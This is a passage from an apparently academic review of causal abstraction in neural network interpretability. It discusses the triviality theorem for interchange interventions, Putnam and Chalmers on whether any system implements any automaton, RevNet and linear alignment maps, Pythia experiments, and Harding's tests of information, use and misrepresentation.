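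Feucht and colleagues then checked the result without relying on swaps. They gave each unit in the layer 18 block an overlap score, which is the length of its output vector's projection into the subspace that DAS had found for sums, divided by the vector's full length. In plain addition, 28 units, about 0.2 percent of the block, scored above the threshold of 0.4. The units fall into groups that track the sum at different periods. For example, two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and others respond to its last digit. Switching off all 28 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 percent. When they kept these 28 and switched off all the other units in the block, accuracy was still 86 percent.

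## The objection that any algorithm can be found in any network

If every network passed the swap test for every algorithm, passing it would show nothing about any particular network. Philosophers raised this worry about physical systems in general long before anyone ran the test on a neural network.

### Rocks, walls and automata

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that anything with the right computational organisation has a mind. If a rock realises every finite automaton, it has that organisation too, and functionalists have to credit it with a mind.

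Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Chalmers calls the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second s2, and so on up to s7. He then defines a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, exactly as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same construction works for any other automaton that takes no input.

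John Searle argued in 1990, in less detail, that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics and depends on an observer. Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. A rock does not give the right outputs, but he argued that any system with the right outputs realises the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, since only outward behaviour would matter.

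Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock did on one occasion. If conditions had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from state a to a different state. The mapping also leaves out any automaton states that the run never reached. To implement an automaton, a system must make the right transition from every state, however it reached that state.

Chalmers then found that this requirement is easy to meet. Any system that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies it for every automaton without inputs. For an automaton with inputs, the right outward behaviour, a dial and a complete record of past inputs are enough. In his example, one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it also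 implements the second, because every sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state and we can map each state to the one the prime-tester would have reached.

Chalmers responded by using combinatorial state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, and its rules specify how each component's next value depends on the current values. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and its transitions must follow the rules for every combination of component values. A system could still meet these requirements without the right organisation if each region recorded the entire previous state. But with three components, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic system. Chalmers thought that even such imaginary systems should not count as implementations,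 perhaps because no uniform mechanism lies behind their transitions, but he left the exact condition open.

He also explained why the regions need to be separate. If we may read each component's value off the whole system by "an arbitrary global mapping", the components no longer interact as independent parts, and the automaton loses its extra structure.

Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's counterfactual requirement, because interchange interventions test what would have happened if the network's internal state had been different. Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a more precise version of his account, with the components of his automata as causal variables. But an alignment map recodes a whole layer at once, so it is a global mapping. Rotations are very restricted mappings, but a map that only has to be invertible comes close to the arbitrary mapping that Chalmers warned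 about.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. According to their Theorem 1, if an algorithm and a network meet five assumptions, the network's layers can be invertibly recoded so that every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts, which makes IIA 100 percent. This includes swaps of several variables at once and swaps of values that result from earlier swaps, as long as all the values can be traced back to real inputs.

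The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state from which the rest of the network produces that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
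5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption can fail if a layer discards information, but Sutter and colleagues proved that it holds with probability 1 for transformers, the design behind current language models, when their weights are random and their activations have unlimited precision. That proof applies only before training, as *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) points out. However, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that covers transformer language models under conditions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, meets. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may not be the most probable under any hidden state, though this seems rare.

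Together, the second and fifth assumptions closely resemble Chalmers's input record and his requirement of the right outward behaviour. The fifth also makes the theorem narrower than the slogan "any algorithm, any network", because the proof does not cover networks that cannot do the task. The claim about those networks rests on experiments.

### How the proof works

A made-up example is a network that takes two shapes, each a circle or a square, and outputs whether they are the same. One of its layers has two units, h1 and h2. The rest of the network uses only h1, and outputs "same" if h1 is positive and "different" otherwise. The unused unit, h2, has a different value for each of the four possible inputs.

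| Input | Shapes | Correct answer | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Recoded state (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | circle, circle | same | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | circle, square | different | (−1, 6) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | square, circle | different | (−1, 7) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | square, square | same | (1, 8) | (4, 4) |

The network has already compared the two shapes by this layer, and h1 holds the result. A hypothesis that the layer stores the first shape for later layers to compare with the second would therefore be false.

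With linear maps, the swap test correctly rejects the proposal. Inputs 1 and 4 both give h1 a value of 1. Putting the first shape from either input into the other should make the two shapes differ, so h1 should fall to 0 or below in both cases. But under any linear map, the two swaps move h1 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so at least one of them leaves h1 at 1 or higher, and the network wrongly outputs "same".

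The recoding in the proof avoids this problem in four steps:

1. Give every hidden state that a real input produces two new coordinates, p and q, each of which identifies the input by itself. Assign p to the variable "first shape", so that 1 or 2 means a circle and 3 or 4 means a square. Keep q as the spare coordinate.
2. Perform a swap by replacing the base's p with the source's. With input 1 as the base and input 4 as the source, the result is (4, 1). No real input produces this pair, so we are still free to decide which hidden state it stands for.
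3. Work out the answer that the algorithm would give. The pair (4, 1) identifies both inputs, so the first shape is the square from input 4, the second is the circle from input 1, and the answer is "different".
4. Choose an unused hidden state from which the network answers "different", such as (−1, 14), and let (4, 1) stand for it.

The next table gives the hidden state after every swap of the first shape. In each new state, h2 is the number of the base followed by the number of the source.

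| Base | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) same | (1, 12) same | (−1, 13) different | (−1, 14) different |
| 2 | (−1, 21) different | (−1, 6) different | (1, 23) same | (1, 24) same |
| 3 | (1, 31) same | (1, 32) same | (−1, 7) different | (−1, 34) different |
| 4 | (−1, 41) different | (−1, 42) different | (1, 43) same | (1, 8) same |

All 16 answers match the algorithm, so IIA is 100 percent. The recoding is also invertible, because each pair has its own hidden state and we can match the remaining points of the plane one-to-one in any way we like. Yet the network never compares a stored first shape with the second. We made that comparison ourselves when we filled in the table, and the network contributed only four distinct hidden states and some way of reaching each answer.

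The full proof does the same for any number of inputs. The inputs can be listed, but a coordinate can take any real value, and there are too many real numbers to list, so there are always enough labels. There are also always enough unused hidden states, because if a hidden state leads to an answer without a tie, so does every state close enough to it, and there are too many of these to list as well. The spare coordinate preserves the record of the base input, so the construction can be repeated layer by layer.

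The theorem requires each coordinate to be able to hold a complete record of the input. The same requirement made Chalmers's imaginary systems grow larger than the universe. The theorem avoids this growth because a real number has unlimited digits, but a computer stores only a few digits per activation, so strictly the theorem describes an idealised network.

The example also suggests why the fifth assumption matters less in practice than in the proof. Suppose h1 were 1 for all four inputs, so the network always answered "same" and was right half the time. The 12 swaps between different inputs could still go to the states in the table. Only the four cases in which base and source are the same input would use the network's own states, and two of those would be wrong. IIA would be 14 out of 16, or 87.5 percent. With a thousand inputs paired at random, the base and source would rarely be the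 same, and IIA could reach 99.95 percent even if the network were still right only half the time.

### Learning such maps from data

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since constructing it takes perfect information about the network and its hidden states. They therefore tested whether gradient descent could learn maps that also work on new swaps. They compared three kinds:

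- Identity maps leave the hidden state as it is, so each variable has to occupy a group of units. A search adds units to the group one at a time.
- Linear maps are rotations (possibly with a reflection), as in DAS.
- Non-linear maps are reversible residual networks, or RevNets. A RevNet repeatedly changes one half of the values by adding something computed from the other half, and subtracting the same amount undoes each step. More layers and more units per layer make it more flexible.

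The first task was hierarchical equality, on which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was more than 99 percent accurate. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 others. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer. The more flexible map thus removed the pattern that had seemed to show where in the network the two equalities were separately available.

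Sutter and colleagues then tested an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible RevNets still reached an IIA of more than 80 percent on swaps outside their training set, well above chance. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high IIA too.

The experiment on the distributive law of logic is perhaps more informative, because the experimenters knew which algorithm the network used. The input is three pairs of objects. Let A, B and C stand for "the first pair match", "the second pair match" and "the third pair match". One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately and answers yes if either is true. The other computes "B" and "A or C" separately and answers yes if both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate contents differ.

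Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm by performing swaps during training and adjusting the network's weights until the swaps had the right effects at its second layer. They trained another network to use the second algorithm in the same way. The table shows IIA when the maps looked for each algorithm at that layer:

| Network trained to use | Kind of map | IIA for its own algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
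|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | identity or linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| "A and B", "B and C" | RevNet | near perfect | almost as high |
| B, "A or C" | identity or linear | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| B, "A or C" | RevNet | perfect | perfect |

The simple maps picked out the right algorithm in both networks, while the RevNets could hardly tell the two apart. These networks had learned the task thoroughly, so the problem is not confined to untrained ones. (Several algorithms may fit one network even when the map is simple, which is a separate difficulty.)

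### Indirect objects in Pythia

The second main task used the Pythia language models. In indirect object identification, a text introduces two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names, which is ABAB when the giver was named first and ABBA when the giver was named second. The answer is the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. Only the two names counted as possible outputs, so guessing would be right half the time.

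Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million swaps in a middle layer of the model, with half of the dimensions assigned to the variable. They compared Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

With RevNets, IIA was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. These models had not been trained on any text, so they could not have learned about names or giving. The search also succeeded on the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which still cannot do the task, though IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models become bunched together late in training, which would leave the RevNet less usable information for telling inputs apart. If so, training made the algorithm harder to find for a reason unrelated to the task.

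The saved copies of the 410M model show how the result depends on the map. This model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000:

| Map | IIA during training of the 410M model |
|---|---|
| RevNet with eight layers | near perfect at every step, including before training |
| RevNet with four layers | mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNets with one or two layers | perfect only later in training |
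| Linear | rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and approaches perfect only in the fully trained model |

The eight-layer RevNet gave the same result for a model that could do the task and one that could not. The linear map's IIA followed the model's ability much more closely, as a test of what the model has learned should. But it was not fully reliable, since it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this to suggest that even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

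### Where the search failed

On the hierarchical equality task, all three kinds of map, including the RevNets, did no better than chance for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Their IIA was about 50 percent. According to the theorem, a suitable map should exist for this algorithm too.

To find the cause, Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had discarded the identity of the objects, which would violate the second assumption. They drew ten samples of 1.28 million inputs each, and no sample contained two inputs with the same hidden state. They then trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps and tested it on those same swaps. IIA rose above 99 percent, whereas with 1.28 million training swaps it had stayed below 55 percent even on the training set. The RevNet could memorise 1,000 swaps but lacked the capacity for the very complicated map that the full set required.

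The distances between hidden states help explain this. The closest pair of states with the same values for both equalities was about 0.0006 apart in the first layer and about 0.0003 apart in the third. The closest pair with different values was about 0.011 apart in the first layer and about 0.015 apart in the third. Information about the individual objects therefore remains, but only in tiny differences that a map of limited flexibility can hardly use.

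This failure weakens the practical form of the objection. A RevNet of a given size does not find every algorithm in every network, and here it found the same contents as DAS and missed the same one. But the RevNet failed because of its size, and a larger one might succeed. Without a reason to prefer one size, an experimenter cannot treat the failure as evidence about the network being studied.

A different choice of test data had a larger effect on the language models. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training set, they could no longer find a map that worked for the randomly initialised 410M model. For the fully trained model, the RevNet map still achieved perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high. The maps for the random model had evidently depended on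 the particular names. Wu and colleagues similarly found that maps for the untrained version of Alpaca failed on new prompts.

Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, even with a flexible map. Testing on new inputs may not help with the distributive law, where both algorithms fitted a trained network on inputs the search had not used.

Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model that had started from different random weights. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the RevNet could not find the algorithm in the trained model. The researchers suspect that the RevNet's own training went badly, since its error often stayed high for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. A low IIA with a flexible map can therefore result from a failure of optimisation.

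### The non-linear representation dilemma

Each kind of map in these experiments corresponds to an assumption about how networks encode contents. Identity maps suit contents encoded in particular units, and linear maps suit contents encoded linearly, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes. A RevNet allows almost any encoding. The definition of causal abstraction is compatible with all three kinds of map.

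Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If experimenters allow only linear maps, the result depends on an assumption about encoding that the test does not check. If they allow any invertible map, every network that meets the theorem's conditions passes the test for every algorithm, so passing is uninformative.

Neither option would be troubling if all contents were linear, but networks compute non-linear functions, and there is no obvious reason why all their contents should be linear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some are not, including work on syntax in language models and on sequences in recurrent networks (which process their input one step at a time). Other cases are less clear. Language models appear to represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and some researchers count such shapes as linear in a broader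 sense, because a flat subspace of a few dimensions can contain them. DAS could miss a truly non-linear content that the network uses.

One response is to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who train probes have faced the same trade-off for years, since a complex enough probe can memorise its target. Some compared how well a probe learned the real labels with how well it learned arbitrary ones. Others reported accuracy at several levels of complexity, or preferred the probe that gave the shortest description of the data. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the matter, and the move from probes to interventions has brought the problem back in a new form.

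The Pythia results offer some support for linear maps, because these followed the 410M model's ability during training and the larger RevNets did not. Sutter and colleagues say that they share the intuition but cannot turn it into an argument. The reasoning risks circularity, because researchers would choose the map that gives the results they expect and then use it to find out how the network encodes contents. In the distributive law experiment, researchers had an independent check because they had built the algorithm into the network, but nobody has such a check for a language model trained on ordinary text.

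Their practical advice is to decide case by case. Researchers with good reason to think that a particular content is linear can restrict themselves to linear maps. Others have to weigh accuracy against complexity and defend the balance they choose. Even linear maps may not be restrictive enough, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that they can also find spurious contents. Geiger and colleagues recognise that looser limits on the map may yield too many contents, but they think the question of which maps to admit is best approached by asking which algorithms help us generalise and predict.

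## The view that finding an algorithm is easy and explaining with it is hard

Under certain assumptions, Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some recoding maps the network onto the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that such a network does implement all those algorithms, rather than adopt a stricter definition of implementation. They restrict what counts as an explanation instead, because few of the algorithms help explain what the network does, especially on inputs that nobody has tried.

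### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some invertible recoding (the translation). They first propose that this is necessary for a network to implement an algorithm, under the slogan "no computation without abstraction". By the end, they are inclined to accept that it is also sufficient.

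Whether a network meets the condition depends on which translations we allow. If we allow any one-to-one map, the triviality theorem applies.

The class of maps also determines what counts as an intervention, because the experimenter sets a variable of the translated network by changing the original one. If the map is a rotation, this takes a coordinated change to many units, while a more complicated recoding may require replacing the rules that determine the units' values.

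### A circuit that never compares the faces

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the complicated case with a second circuit for the hierarchical equality task. In the first circuit, which is the algorithm from the earlier experiments, B1 records whether the two shapes match, B2 records whether the two faces match, and the output C records whether B1 equals B2. The second circuit takes the same four inputs but has different intermediate variables:

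- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 if the shapes match
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)), which is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step
- C = D2

No variable in this circuit records whether the faces match. D1 records whether the shapes match, but setting it to 0 or 1 never changes the answer, because C copies D2 and D2 does not depend on D1.

Yet a one-to-one translation turns the second circuit into the first. It sets B1 to D1 and B2 to XNOR(D1, D2), and leaves the inputs and the output unchanged. D2 records whether the two relations agree, so D1 and D2 together determine whether the faces match.

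To set B1 or B2 in the second circuit, we have to find rules for D1 and D2 that leave the other variable undisturbed. Suppose we want B1 to be 1. D1 then has to be 1, while B2 has to go on tracking the faces. B2 is XNOR(D1, D2), which equals D2 when D1 is 1, so the new rule for D2 is XNOR(A3, A4). If we want B1 to be 0, D1 has to be 0. B2 is now the opposite of D2, so the new rule for D2 is XOR(A3, A4), which gives 1 when its inputs differ. The table covers all the cases and gives the output for two different shapes and two matching faces:

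| Setting in the first circuit | Rule for D1 | Rule for D2 | Output on (1, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | XNOR(A1, A2) | original rule | 0 |
| B1 = 1 | 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) | 1 |
| B1 = 0 | 0 | XOR(A3, A4) | 0 |
| B2 = 1 | XNOR(A1, A2) | XNOR(A1, A2) | 0 |
| B2 = 0 | XNOR(A1, A2) | XOR(A1, A2) | 1 |

The outputs are the same as the first circuit's in every row. The last two rows set the variable that the second circuit lacks. To make the circuit behave as if the faces matched, we give D2 a rule that compares only the shapes.

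These new rules are somewhat related to the circuit, since each is what D2's original rule becomes if we hold one pair of inputs fixed. But when the circuit runs normally, no part of it stores a result about the faces for another part to use.

Geiger and colleagues identify the vehicle of a content such as "the two shapes are the same" with the operation that puts the circuit into the state of representing that content. They hold that the vehicle here cannot simply be a set of points in the space of states. When the shapes match, the operation for B1 = 1 leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and in that sense the circuit already represents the match. They hold that it even meets their conditions of information, use and misrepresentation. It seems doubtful that it meets the use condition, though, since the one variable that separately records the match has no effect on anything.

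### Interventions that do not disturb one another

A permissive definition still requires the operations to form an intervention algebra, meaning that they obey the same laws as ordinary interventions that hold variables at constant values. The order in which we set two different variables makes no difference, and if we set the same variable twice, only the later setting counts. In their general theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues show that we can treat operations that obey these laws as ordinary interventions on the translated variables.

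The second circuit shows why this takes care. Suppose we set B2 to 0 and then B1 to 1. After the first step, D2 follows the rule XOR(A1, A2). If we then copied the table's rule for B1 = 1, D2 would follow XNOR(A3, A4), and B2 would depend on the faces again. In the opposite order, D2 would end up with XOR(A1, A2). The result would depend on the order, and neither result would be right.

The solution is to define each operation as a change to whatever rules the circuit has at that moment. "Set B1 to 1" then means setting D1 to 1 and adjusting D2 so that B2 keeps its current rule. If B2 is already fixed at 0, D2 becomes 0. Setting B1 first and then fixing B2 at 0 also gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. The output is 0 in both orders, which is correct because the two relations now disagree. Geiger and colleagues call an operation that turns old rules into new ones an interventional.

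Geiger and colleagues suggest that the triviality theorem could count as a positive result because the operations are modular in this way. Its proof shows how to change "same shape" in a network without changing the algorithm's other variables. On Woodward's account of causal explanation, such control is a mark of a good explanation. They compare the theorem with older results in which researchers inferred internal structure from successful behaviour and presented this as a positive finding.

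They are less sure that anyone could follow the recipe. Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding suitable maps even where they knew one existed. Woodward requires only that a manipulation be possible in principle, but the statistician Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation", requires one that people could carry out. By Holland's standard, many of the algorithms the theorem guarantees would not explain anything.

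### Interventions do not select the variables

Control of this kind can also make a test impossible to fail. In the worked example of the theorem's proof, the algorithm's answer decided which hidden state each swap produced, so no swap could fail. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a similar circularity in causal modelling generally. In its opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A and tells him to leave A alone. He finds an action that changes only B, and she says her prediction was correct. But the prediction could not have failed, because she would count an action as a test only if A stayed the same.

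Jørgensen and colleagues prove that on this reading of "intervention", any causal Bayesian network (a kind of probabilistic causal model) that fits the passive observations is also valid for interventions, and no experiment could refute it. Some readings avoid this circularity, but they also prove that any such reading fails at least one of four intuitive requirements. For swaps in neural networks, the remedy is to decide, before seeing the output, what counts as setting a content. DAS does this in part when it is scored on held-out swaps.

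Even then, the choice of variables remains open. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2, neither of which affects the other. The variables U = 2·P1 + P2 and V = P1 + 2·P2 describe the same system equally well. Suppose P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, so U is 7 and V is 8. Moving only the first particle, to position 0, changes U to 3 and V to 6. An intervention on one variable in the first description is therefore an intervention on two in the second. Likewise, lowering U from 7 to 4 while holding V at 8 moves the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4.

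One might reply that the positions are the real variables because the particles occupy separate regions of space, so changing U alone would require instant coordination between those regions. Spirtes allows that this may settle the matter for particles, but not for most subjects in which researchers look for causes. IQ and personality do not occupy separate regions, and neither do inflation and GDP. The same is true of two contents spread over one layer of a network.

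Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, a widely used class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He writes that the two sets of variables are quite generally indistinguishable, and asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help researchers choose between them.

His title refers to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. All the emeralds we have observed were both green and grue, yet we expect unobserved ones to be green rather than grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* discusses one popular answer, that an observed green emerald would still have been green, but not grue, if nobody had observed it. This kind of answer does not help with the particles, because each description gives correct predictions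 about its own interventions.

Many interventionists therefore set further requirements for variables. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, counts Woodward among those who accept a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease. The same total can contain more LDL, which promotes heart disease, or more HDL, which protects against it, so two trials could set total cholesterol to the same level and get different results.

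Interchange interventions would reveal the problem with a variable like total cholesterol, because two sources with the same total would have different effects after the swap. They would not reveal a problem with U and V, because that redescription merges nothing. Dong adds that well-defined interventions are not sufficient and points to Woodward's work on other considerations. Candidates include how stable a causal relationship is across circumstances and how few relationships the chosen variables require.

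In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that Woodward's original account lacks effective constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads to explanations at too high a level. Geiger and colleagues reach a similar view about networks. Many people feel that the second circuit does not really use the first circuit's algorithm, but interventionism alone cannot justify that feeling, because the translated algorithm can be used to answer the relevant questions about what would have happened.

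### Predicting new inputs and further learning

Geiger and colleagues look for the justification in the purpose of explanations. They find it hard to see what more we could ask of an algorithm if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it would do in other situations. The "task" is also usually too open-ended to define exactly.

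If the three-year-old who succeeds with shapes and faces uses the first circuit's algorithm, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, because she only has to treat the arrows as she treated the faces. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the original test did not measure the ability it was meant to measure. The state they had taken to represent sameness would represent, at best, sameness within a limited domain. Ascribing the content therefore amounts to a prediction that can turn out to be false.

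Such predictions are reliable only if new inputs reach the vehicle in the same way as the old ones did. Geiger and colleagues say this is likely if the vehicles are "native to how the system works". If the only vehicle for "the faces match" is a complicated operation that an experimenter devised, there is little reason to expect the system to use it for arrows, or for dollar and pound signs.

The difference between the two circuits becomes clearer if each already handles shapes and must learn to handle arrows from scratch. The first circuit has to change only the rule for B2, which covers four combinations of two arrows. The second has to change the rule for D2, which covers 16 combinations of shapes and arrows. What it learns about arrows when the shapes match might not carry over to cases where the shapes differ. A researcher who thought the second circuit contained B2 would expect it to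 learn faster than it probably would.

Damage would also distinguish them. If B1 is stuck at 1, the first circuit gives the wrong answer for half of the 16 possible inputs, whereas the second circuit still gives the right answer for every input if D1 is stuck at 1.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the need for native vehicles may also justify a focus on linear maps. Restricting the translation to linear maps does rule out the one proposed for the second circuit. Suppose D1 and D2 are two units in a layer, and we want to swap "the faces match" from a source into a base. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the result should combine different shapes with different faces, so D2 should rise from 0 to 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the result should combine different shapes with matching faces, so D2 should fall from 1 to 0. But the source differs from the base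 by the same amount in both cases, so a swap under a linear map would change D2 by the same amount both times and cannot produce both results.

They do not claim that linear maps are right for every system, and expect that brains and artificial networks may need different restrictions. They also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well. People describe tasks by compact rules, and a system that has to generalise from limited experience may learn similar ones. Some evidence suggests that networks begin to generalise when compact procedures replace memorised cases. This reasoning depends on how a system learns. Geiger and colleagues want a definition of implementation that doesn't depend on learning, which is partly why they keep the definition permissive and set stricter requirements for explanations.

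### Whether contents depend on the explainer

Dong calls the choice of causal variables "a highly pragmatic issue", because variables that suit one study may not suit another. If a network's contents depend on which variables we choose, those contents may seem to depend on our purposes too.

The best reply is that the answer still depends on the network, even if our purposes determine which question we ask. If researchers want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, it is a matter of fact which variables let them do so, and they can be wrong about it. Two psychologists may both want to predict how the child will do with arrows, but if one expects her to succeed and the other expects her to fail, they can't both be right. Almost everyone who studies a network wants to make such predictions, because they want to know how it will behave outside the laboratory. There is good reason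 to count a content as distinct if it supports these predictions and an experimenter can change it without disturbing the others.

The best argument on the other side starts from what Geiger and colleagues have conceded. They suggest that a network's states inherit their contents from the algorithm it implements, and they are inclined to count every abstraction-under-translation as an implementation. Together, these views would give a network the contents of every algorithm that the theorem covers. To avoid this, they need a restriction on content that does not come from implementation. They find it sensible to ascribe only representations that play a pivotal role in generalisation, at least if we are mainly interested in prediction. But someone who wants only to control one fixed behaviour does not need that restriction. Whether the second circuit represents whether the faces match would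 then depend on whether we want to control its present behaviour or predict its further learning.

The idea of a native vehicle might remove this relativity, but Geiger and colleagues do not define it precisely. If the only sign that a vehicle is native is that it predicts well, then being native cannot explain why it predicts well. An independent test would have to be based on how the system itself works, for example on what later layers read or what changes when the system learns.

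On this view, claims that a network encodes distinct contents are hypotheses that experiments can refute, for a stated range of inputs and changes. The view does not give a network a single list of contents that holds whatever anyone wants to explain. This falls short of common sense in the case of Inspector Clouseau, where there should be a fact about which belief led him to conclude that the butler was lying. But we may recover much of that fact through prediction. Suppose Clouseau learns that the hotel was open after all and immediately drops the accusation, although he still believes that the train was not running. This would be good evidence that he had relied on his belief about the hotel, and anyone predicting how he would respond to new information would need to know that.

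## The view that content takes more than a causal role

An interchange intervention tests how a state affects a network's output. Several philosophers hold that a state needs more than the right effects to have a content. On their accounts, a successful intervention shows at most that the state meets some of the conditions, and testing the rest requires other experiments.

### Harding's three tests

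Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, introduced the conditions of information, use and misrepresentation that she, Geiger and Icard later adopted. She also gave each condition a test:

| Condition | Test | The state meets the condition if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to predict the property from the state | the probe's average error on new inputs is low enough |
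| Use | "Ablate": make the state less informative about the property and leave its other contents alone | the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | "Correct": make the state indicate the property's true value and leave its other contents alone | the output gets better |

The first test relies on a standard measure, the mutual information between a property Z and a hidden state h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

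H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before observing the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so if a probe is accurate, the state must carry a good deal of information about the property.

The other two tests are harder to carry out because nobody knows how the later layers read the state. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. If the rest of the network is linear, for example, only linear probes are plausible stand-ins. An ablation has to make every plausible and successful probe less certain. Harding leaves the exact choice of probes open, but her approach bears on the dilemma about which maps to allow because it ties the choice to what the network itself can compute. The idea of a native vehicle lacked this kind of independent standard.

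Both interventions must also leave other contents unchanged. Suppose BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children ... at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This could be because BERT was using that information, or because the intervention scrambled the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activations may also carry. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. Experimenters can't check every property, so they have to choose the ones that figure in plausible rival explanations. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention separates them, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

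Iterative null space projection, a common method of erasing a content, fails this requirement. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that other contents may partly lie along the removed directions. A non-linear probe can also sometimes recover the content the method was supposed to erase.

### A misrepresentation worked by hand

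A flawed version of the handmade equality network shows how the three tests are related. Suppose the network handles ten shapes, the two shapes match in half the trials, and all mismatched pairs are equally common. As before, units H1 and H2 are both 0 when the shapes match, and one of them is 1 when they differ, except that a cross followed by a star also leaves both at 0. The units for the faces work perfectly.

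- **Information.** The state of H1 and H2 carries 0.96 bits about whether the shapes match, out of a possible 1 bit.
- **Use.** As a rough form of ablation, we replace H1 and H2 with their values from a randomly chosen trial and leave the units for the faces alone. Accuracy drops from 99.4 to 50 percent.
- **Misrepresentation.** We show the network a cross, a star and two smiling faces. The output is 0, which means "same", but the right answer is "different". If we set H1 to 1 and change nothing else in that layer, the output becomes 0.01, which means "different".

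Correcting the state corrects the answer, so by Harding's test the state had misrepresented the shapes as the same.

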